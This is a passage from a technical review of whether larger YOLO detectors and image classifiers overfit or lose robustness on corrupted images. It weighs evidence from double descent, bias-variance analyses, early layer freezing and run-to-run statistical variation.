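If $s=0.5$, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Chance could then explain the gap between the n and s models, but the 5.4-point gap between n and x would be far too large for that.

The results at 1,280 pixels may also be incomplete. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi report 180 runs but say they excluded configurations that ran out of graphics memory. In one passage they write that they tested all five model sizes only at 416 pixels.

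The 22-fold efficiency advantage the paper reports for nano over extra-large comes almost entirely from file size. Efficiency here means mAP50 divided by the model's size in megabytes, and the extra-large file is 21 times as large. The result helps in choosing a detector for a small device, since the extra parameters brought no clear gain in accuracy, but it does not show that those parameters did much harm.

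### Whether overfitting caused the result

Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi attribute the result to too many parameters for the available data. As evidence, they plot accuracy against the ratio of parameters to training images,

$$\rho=\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training images. Accuracy falls as $\rho$ rises. However, it would do so even if size had no effect, because reducing the number of images lowers accuracy and raises $\rho$ at the same time. Suppose that accuracy depends only on the data, so that $A=a+c\log_{10}n$. If every size is trained on every amount of data, a line through all the results has the slope

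$$b=-c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}n)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}N)+\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}n)}$$

With the five sizes and four amounts of data in this experiment, $b$ is about $-0.4c$. A downward trend is therefore not evidence that larger models overfit. Comparing sizes separately at each amount of data would be a better test.

Larger models seemed to need more data. Training on the full dataset instead of half of it raised YOLO11l's score by 2.5 points and YOLO11n's by only 0.7. This resembles the results for classifiers, where size usually helped more when data were plentiful. But because the number of epochs was fixed at 50, doubling the images also doubled the training steps, so YOLO11l may have needed longer training rather than more varied images.

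Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi combine these two possibilities. They cite the risk of overfitting and also apply a rule from language models, under which a model needs about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. Counting each 16×16-pixel patch as one piece, they estimate that YOLO11x had about a twentieth of the data it needed, and they call the larger models undertrained. Training longer on the same images would help distinguish the two explanations, but they did not vary the number of epochs.

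They also argue that pre-training on COCO gave the larger models no advantage, because without further training every size scored below 0.5 on the solar panels. But COCO has no class for solar panels, so a detector trained only on it would score close to zero even if its features were useful. Training the same models from random weights would be a fairer test.

Larger models do not always lose to smaller ones when the dataset is small. When Niżeniec and colleagues trained detectors on their small set of workshop tools, also for 50 epochs, the nano and extra-large versions of YOLOv10 scored almost the same on clean test images. The tools lay on a plain background under one fixed camera, which makes them much easier to detect than solar panels in unfamiliar cities. Augmentation raised the average score of each YOLO generation by 18 to 23 points.

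### YOLOv8 on VisDrone

*Systematic Evaluation of YOLOv8 Variants for UAV-Based Object Detection* (Liu and Juang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a much larger drop. Liu and Juang trained four sizes of YOLOv8 on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs of city streets with 6,471 training and 548 validation images. The average image contains about 41 objects, and the average object is only 22 pixels across.

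| YOLOv8 version | Parameters (millions) | Image width (pixels) | Images per batch | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 11 | 640 | 16 | 6.1 |
| m | 26 | 640 | 16 | 9.7 |
| l | 44 | 640 | 8 | 12.7 |
| l | 44 | 1,280 | 4 | 15.9 |
| x | 68 | 1,280 | 1 | 7.3 |

Larger models did better until the extra-large version, which scored less than half as much as the large version (l) at the same resolution. Its training stopped at epoch 89 of 300 planned because the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, had become unstable.

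Liu and Juang mainly blame the batch size. The graphics card had too little memory to process more than one 1,280-pixel image at a time with YOLOv8x. YOLOv8 uses batch normalization, which rescales each value $v$ in a channel according to the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of that channel in the current batch:

$$\hat v=\frac{v-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The mean and variance are fairly steady when a batch has several images, but with only one they depend on that image's content and can change sharply from one step to the next. During testing, the network instead uses averages collected over training, which may fit a single image poorly.

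This explanation is plausible, but Liu and Juang did not test it. They could have done so by training YOLOv8x at 640 pixels with the same batch size as YOLOv8l, or by using group normalization, which does not depend on the batch. They suggest trying group normalization in future work. In the conclusion they also blame overfitting, but they report no scores on the training images.

Small batches might have affected the largest solar-panel models too. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used batches of 2 to 64 images, depending on model size and image resolution. To compensate for small batches, they added up the gradients from several before each weight update. This makes the updates less noisy, but batch normalization still uses only the images in each small batch. The extra-large model did worst at 1,280 pixels, where its batches were presumably smallest.

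### Low scores at every size

All the YOLOv8 scores on VisDrone are low enough to raise doubts about the experiment. Liu and Juang do not compare them with YOLOv8 models that other researchers trained on the dataset, which would be the most direct check. They cite much higher results for other detectors, including 31.9 mAP50 for Cascade R-CNN and 38.1 for YOLO-HV, a modified YOLOv5. For RetinaNet, an older detector, with the same backbone, they give 21.4 in the text but 9.6 in a table.

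They attribute the 22-point gap between YOLO-HV and their best model to YOLO-HV's special components and training. However, the gains they list for three of those components add up to only 7.8 points, and they estimate that differences in training and testing account for another two or three, which leaves about half of the gap unexplained.

Subtracting the same gains from YOLO-HV's score would leave roughly 27 to 30, if the gains are additive and refer to the same measure. Liu and Juang list ordinary YOLOv5 models at only 3.8 and 5.1. A fault in how they trained or tested the models could have lowered every score, so the drop from 15.9 to 7.3 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of size.

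Their rule of thumb, about 150 training images per million parameters, is just as uncertain because it is based on the one failed model. For the 7,180 solar-panel images, it gives a model size of about 48 million parameters, but the best model in that experiment had 9.5 million.

### From clean images to corrupted ones

Neither drone experiment tested the models on corrupted images. A larger model that does worse on clean photographs may also do worse on noisy ones, but not necessarily.

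Under medium noise, the smallest YOLO12 model (n) kept about 41% of its clean score and the largest (x) kept about 73%. If the YOLO11 models trained on solar panels at 1,280 pixels kept the same percentages, n would fall from 44.4 to about 18 and x from 39.0 to about 28, so the larger model would lose on clean images but win on noisy ones. This is only an illustration, because the percentages come from different models and a stricter measure. Still, a smaller model's win on clean images is not by itself evidence about how well either model resists corruption.

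### Reading training curves

Curves of the model's results after each epoch could help distinguish the proposed causes. One curve covers the training images, and the other covers the validation images, which the model does not learn from.

| Cause | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | keep improving | improve, then get worse |
| Unfinished training | still improving at the end | still improving at the end |
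| Unstable training | jump or suddenly get worse | jump or suddenly get worse |

A gap between the training and validation curves does not prove that overfitting made the model worse. Most networks do better on the images they were trained on, and a validation score can keep rising while the gap widens. Augmentation can also hide the gap by making the training images harder. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used mosaic augmentation, which combines several images into one, and turned it off for the last ten epochs. The training loss could have changed abruptly at that point even if the model generalized just as well as before.

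They report the score of the version of each model that did best on the validation images, so a decline late in training would not have lowered it. They also refer to learning curves, but these plot accuracy against the amount of training data, not epochs. Liu and Juang describe YOLOv8x's loss as unstable and YOLOv8l's as smooth, but show no curves for either.

*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* (2026), a preprint that compares the medium-sized versions of five YOLO generations, does include validation curves. The models were trained on about 940 images of people and human-like objects. Their validation scores rose most during the first 100 to 150 epochs and then levelled off, which suggests that training had finished and that continuing it did no obvious harm. The preprint does not include the training curves needed to see how closely the models fitted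 their training images.

Those models needed at least twice as many epochs as any solar-panel model received. The smallest solar-panel training set was about the same size (roughly 720 to 900 images), so some solar-panel models may have stopped training too early. However, the tasks and training settings differ, and only the missing curves could show whether this happened.

YOLOv8x's training was unstable and probably also stopped too early. Liu and Juang planned to lower the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 over 300 epochs. On that schedule the rate was still about 0.008 at epoch 89, so the model never reached the later stage of training, when smaller changes to the weights might have steadied it.

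## Testing the overfitting explanation

According to the overfitting explanation for reversals, a larger model can fit the clean training images more closely, and it does so using features specific to clean images. Corruption then destroys those features, so the larger model loses more accuracy than the smaller one. Each of these claims has some support for neural networks in general, but there is little evidence that larger networks depend more on such features. When researchers change only a network's width, the wider networks usually do better on altered images.

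### A larger loss without a lower score

Even if the whole chain is true, the larger model need not score lower on corrupted images. Suppose that part of a model's accuracy, $R$, comes from features that survive corruption, and the rest, $F$, from features that corruption destroys. Then

$$A_{\mathrm{clean}}=R+F,\qquad A_{\mathrm{corrupted}}=R$$

Two invented models show what follows.

| Model | $R$ | $F$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Share kept |
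|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Larger | 32 | 14 | 46 | 32 | 70% |

The larger model loses more accuracy but still does better on corrupted images. It would do worse only if $R$ fell, which would mean that fragile features had replaced robust ones instead of adding to them.

The overfitting explanation could therefore account for why nano YOLO models lose fewer points to blur than larger ones. It can account for a larger model's lower score on corrupted images only if we also assume that fragile features displace robust ones.

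### Capacity to fit the training images

Image classifiers can memorise images even when no general rule connects them with their labels. Attri and Guth (2026) showed this in *Memorization in image classification* by training convolutional networks on images with randomised labels or pixels. The networks sometimes needed to see each image fewer times to memorise a larger set.

A network that could memorise its training images may still learn something simpler when the labels are real. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, estimated the complexity of trained classifiers by their effective dimensionality:

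$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves when the parameters move in one direction, and $z$ is a constant. A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its $\lambda_i$ is far above $z$, and almost 0 if it is far below. With $z=1$ and values of 9, 1 and 0.01, the sum is $0.90+0.50+0.01=1.41$, so this three-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of about 1.4.

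In most of the model families tested, including the classifier versions of YOLOv8, effective dimensionality fell as the models grew. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the small CIFAR images were exceptions. Models with lower effective dimensionality also kept more of their accuracy under Gaussian noise. These are correlations, so they don't prove that lower effective dimensionality made the models robust. But they are evidence against the assumption that a network with more parameters is always more complex in the sense that matters for overfitting.

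### Features that corruption destroys

Some features inside a network change much more than others when the image is corrupted. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranked the channels in the first stage of a ResNet-18 by how much their output changed relative to the change in the image. It then switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half and trained a new final layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy to corruption when it kept the stable half. This supports the claim that corruption lowers accuracy through particular fragile features.

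Stable features were also rarer in the network's deeper layers. This comparison was between layers of one network, so it doesn't show that deeper networks are more fragile. In the open-vocabulary detectors in Robust Onion, clean and pixelated images overlapped more in the deeper layers, although the two studies measured different things.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks rely more on fragile features. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that extra parameters can make a network rely more on misleading cues, such as the background or texture. But among the ResNeXts trained on Instagram images, the three wider networks relied on texture slightly less than the narrowest one.

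### What each cause predicts

If overfitting causes a reversal, the larger model should have a wider gap between its training and validation scores, though such a gap does not prove overfitting. Tracking both models' accuracy during training and finding which changes remove the reversal are better ways to distinguish the possible causes.

| Cause | Larger model's corrupted accuracy during training | Change that should remove the reversal | After retraining with new random seeds |
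|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | peaks, then falls along with clean validation accuracy | more clean images or earlier stopping | recurs |
| Specialization to clean images | may fall while clean validation accuracy still rises | more varied images, especially noisy or blurred ones | recurs |
| Too little training | still rising at the end | more training steps | recurs |
| Settings that suit one size better | no fixed pattern | tuning the settings for each size | recurs with the same settings |
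| Quantization | normal before conversion | keeping full precision | may depend on the calibration images |
| Chance | no fixed pattern | averaging several runs | comes and goes |

As with Swin Base, if a model resists corruption better after training on more data, researchers can't tell whether the original problem was overfitting or specialization unless they control what the new images contain. More data also doesn't improve every overfitted model. The conference version of *Deep Double Descent* describes conditions under which even quadrupling the number of training examples makes a model worse.

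### Double descent

In the textbook account of overfitting, test error falls as a model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that in many deep-learning tasks the error falls again as the model grows further. It also found the same rise and fall over the course of training.

The peak usually lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its whole training set. A network of that size has few ways to fit every example, so a wrong label can distort what it learns about correctly labelled ones. A much larger network has many ways to fit them all, and training tends to find a smoother one. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) illustrates this with a degree-1,000 polynomial fitted by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks.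 The polynomial passes through every training point and still follows the true curve quite closely.

Double descent can therefore make a larger model worse than a smaller one through ordinary overfitting, but an even larger model should then perform better again. YOLO-World showed a similar pattern on pixelated images, where X scored below L and the still larger XL scored above both. However, X scored higher than L on clean images, whereas double descent involves a rise in error on clean test images.

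Mislabelled training examples make the peak much more visible. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports an experiment with two-layer networks and 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With correct labels, test error fell steadily as the networks widened. A peak began to form when the researchers made 10 or 20% of the labels wrong. Five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a peak even without added errors, possibly because the dataset already contains more wrong labels than MNIST.

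Training time also matters. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the labels wrong. Within 4,000 epochs, test error rose and then fell a second time only in networks above a certain width. A comparison after a fixed number of epochs could therefore measure the larger network while its error is temporarily high.

Early stopping means ending training when validation accuracy is best, or using the model version saved at that point. It makes double descent less likely, which may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of increasingly large vision transformers, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) likewise concludes that larger models trained with early stopping usually perform better when labelled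 data are plentiful and mostly correct.

Double descent probably does not explain most of the reversals in released ImageNet and COCO models, because the larger model usually had the higher clean score. It is more plausible for small datasets with many labelling errors, but the solar-panel and VisDrone experiments did not include the tests needed to detect it.

### Errors that all networks share

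Overfitting to particular training images should make networks trained on different images disagree with one another. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, used this idea to split the error on corrupted images into two parts. If $f$ is a network's output, $\bar f$ the average output of networks trained on different samples of images and $y$ the correct answer, then

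$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

for each image, and the researchers average both parts over all test images. Bias is the error that the networks share, and variance comes from their disagreement.

Suppose every network gives the correct class of a noisy image a probability of 0.2. For that class alone, the squared bias is $0.8^2=0.64$ and the variance is zero. If instead half of the networks give 0 and half give 0.4, the squared bias is still 0.64 but the variance is 0.04. Overfitting would mainly raise the variance, whereas specialization to clean images would mainly raise the bias, because every network trained on clean images would fail in a similar way.

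Yang, Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, with 25,000 images each. They varied only the width, or number of filters, from an eighth to four times the usual, and trained six copies at each width. On clean test images, bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose and then fell. Total error kept falling because bias was much larger than variance.

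They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types to the CIFAR-10 test images. Bias and variance both increased, but most of the additional error came from bias. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary overfitting is not the main reason networks lose accuracy on corrupted images. The result is compatible with specialization, but it may not carry over to large detectors because the networks and images were small.

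Unlike extra width, extra depth (from 18 to 34 to 50 layers) generally reduced bias but increased variance, on both clean and corrupted images. On clean images, variance rose by only about 0.01, which was small compared with the fall in bias, so deeper networks usually still did better. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that adding layers beyond some depth may do harm.

Their experiments also show a wider network doing worse without any added label errors. When they trained on only 10,000 images, the cross-entropy loss on test images first rose with width and then fell. This loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so accuracy may not have followed the same pattern.

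The width at which variance peaks depends on the task. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) describes Wide-ResNet28 networks trained on 10,000 images at a time. Variance peaked at a width of 32 on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. The same series of model sizes could therefore lie on the rising side of the peak for one dataset and on the falling side for another.

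### Wider networks under attack, noise and occlusion

Gupta and colleagues trained three network designs at ten widths each: a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Within each design, they changed only the width and kept the depth, training settings and 1,000-epoch limit the same.

Error on clean test data did not rise in the largest networks. When Gupta and colleagues attacked the networks with small input changes designed to cause mistakes, the larger ones made substantially fewer errors. Attacks can fail for technical reasons and make a network look safer than it is, so the researchers repeated the test with a combination of four attacks and checked for known ways that attacks fail. The result did not change.

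This contradicts the idea that extra width necessarily makes a network fragile. But resistance to attacks is only indirect evidence about resistance to corruption. Gupta and colleagues also tested the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, so their results would not show harm from overfitting late in training.

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, tested ordinary noise and occlusion on much smaller networks, each with one hidden layer. The networks had to tell handwritten fours from nines. Kumar measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. For the occlusion test, he blacked out a random 7×7-pixel square in each 28×28-pixel image.

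| Hidden units | Parameters | F1 under occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18,865 | 0.847 |
| 48 | 37,729 | 0.860 |
| 64 | 50,305 | 0.862 |

The score rose by 0.013 from 24 to 48 units but by only 0.002 from 48 to 64. Kumar averaged over three random seeds but does not report how much the results varied between them on the occlusion test, so the 0.002 gain could easily be chance. Under Gaussian noise, the 64-unit network did better than the 24-unit one at every noise level.

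Some of the improvement probably came from better performance on clean digits, which also kept rising slightly up to 64 units. Larger models did not always do better on clean digits either, as 12 units beat 16. Kumar attributes such small reversals to the difficulty of training rather than to overfitting. However, removing many of the smallest weights after training sometimes improved the validation score slightly, which he takes as a possible sign of minor overfitting.

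In a similar comparison on the much larger ImageNet, the wider network again had enough data and did better on both clean and corrupted images. WideResNet-50-2 has the same depth as ResNet-50 but more channels inside each block. *Suppress and Diversify* reports a clean accuracy of 78.3% for WideResNet-50-2 and 75.7% for ResNet-50. The wider network's mCE was also 3.9 to 5.0 points lower on four sets of corrupted images.

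### Corrupted accuracy during training

If a large model gradually overfits during training, an earlier version should handle corruption better than the final one. Networks trained to resist attacks can follow this pattern, with robustness peaking early and then declining. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern with ordinary corruption inside a ResNet-18.

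They compared the network's features for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. In the shallow layers, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and then became less similar, especially under severe corruption. Similarity did not decline steadily in the deeper layers. The comparison measures similarity between features, not the whole network's accuracy.

To test whether the change mattered, they stopped training the shallow layers earlier than the rest. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. They repeated the experiment with five other networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives the mCE averaged over four sets of corrupted images.

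| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary → early freezing (%) | Average mCE, ordinary → early freezing |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6 → 84.2 | 94.2 → 92.6 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4 → 85.8 | 89.8 → 89.2 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1 → 93.4 | 60.2 → 56.9 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6 → 92.5 | 71.4 → 66.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 88.0 → 77.2 |

WideResNet-50, by far the largest of the five networks, gained the most from early freezing. This is consistent with larger networks losing more robustness late in training, and is some of the best evidence for a link with size. However, the networks also differ in design, so comparing WideResNets of different sizes would be a better test. Even without freezing, WideResNet-50 had a lower mCE than the much smaller MobileNetV2.

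Specialization explains the clean scores better than overfitting does. If late training had made the shallow layers overfit, freezing them should have improved accuracy on unseen clean images. Accuracy rose for two networks but fell slightly for the other three, including the one whose robustness improved most.

The same pattern appeared in a detector, YOLOv5. The researchers' training method lowered its mAP on clean COCO images from 39.8 to 37.9 but raised its score on corrupted images from 19.9 to 24.3. Faster R-CNN gained only 0.4 points on corrupted images and lost 0.6 on clean ones.

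Freezing the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at any point from epoch 0 to epoch 40 gave better results than ordinary training, and earlier freezing was slightly better. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these layers with their random starting weights, so the benefit does not seem to depend on robust features learned early in training. Preventing clean images from shaping the shallow layers may be enough.

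To test the overfitting explanation directly, researchers could save a small and a large model every few epochs and score each version on clean and corrupted validation images. If the larger model led on corrupted images at first but later fell behind, its clean score when it fell behind would help distinguish overfitting from specialization. Many developers select the version with the best clean score, which protects against overfitting but not against specialization. The comparisons of YOLO sizes did not track accuracy on corrupted images in this way.

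### Augmentation at different sizes

If a larger model's problem is that it depends on clean images, training on altered images should help it more than a smaller model. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results for a small and a larger classifier, each trained in the ordinary way and with a newer recipe that uses stronger augmentation.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary → newer recipe (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C, ordinary → newer recipe |
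|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 → 72.1 | 86.2 → 86.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 80.7 | 76.7 → 66.5 |

The larger ResNet-50 gained far more on corrupted images than the small MobileNetV2, which fits the prediction. But it also gained much more on clean images, and MobileNetV2 may have lacked the capacity to learn from the harder training images. The two networks also differ in design, and the recipe changed training settings besides augmentation.

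By contrast, among the YOLOv5 models in the SimROD study, which share a design, AugMix helped the smallest and slightly hurt the largest. Training on the test corruptions also reduced the larger model's lead. The larger model had less room to improve because it was already better on corrupted images, so these results do not rule out specialization in other detectors.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) provides little evidence about size, because differences in design between its models could easily outweigh any effect of parameter count. Training on altered images often improved AlexNet's average accuracy but lowered that of ResNet-50, which has less than half as many parameters. It usually lowered accuracy for VGG-19 too, the largest of the three.

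### How large a reversal chance can produce

Two training runs of the same model give slightly different scores because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Suppose that a detector has a clean mAP of $C=53$ and a corrupted mAP of $P=47$, so its rPC is 88.7%. Suppose also that both scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, independently of each other. The standard deviation of rPC is then approximately

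$$\sigma_{\mathrm{rPC}}\approx\frac{P}{C}\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.3}{P}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.3}{C}\right)^2}\approx0.0076$$

or about 0.8 percentage points. For the difference between two such detectors, the uncertainty is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which gives about 1.1 points.

These scores are close to those of YOLO12l under blur, where the extra-large version's relative drop was 0.3 points worse. If the two sizes were equally robust, single training runs would differ by at least that much about 78% of the time, so a 0.3-point reversal alone is not evidence that the larger model is less robust. The difference would have to reach about 2.1 points to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. The half-point gap between Swin Small and Swin Base on COCO is also well below 2.1 points.

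The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and the two scores may not vary independently. A run that scores well on clean images will often score well on corrupted ones too, so part of the variation cancels out in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in the difference falls from 1.1 points to about 0.5, which is still larger than the YOLO12 gap. But corrupted scores may vary more than clean ones. If their standard deviation were 0.6 and the scores were independent, the uncertainty would rise to about 1.7 points.

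Chance can also produce reversals when size does help. If the larger model's true rPC were half a point higher, it would still score lower in about a third of comparisons between single runs. Comparing many neighbouring sizes is therefore likely to produce some reversals.

The simplest check is to retrain both models with new seeds. If neither size were better, the larger model would lose five out of five comparisons only about 3% of the time. Confirming a difference as small as 0.3 points would take many more runs. The difference between two single runs has an uncertainty of 1.1 points, so each size would need about 50 runs before the average difference was twice its uncertainty.

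Variation of this size between training runs would not explain the 4.7-point gap between the quantized YOLO12 models, but for those models the relevant variation is between calibrations.
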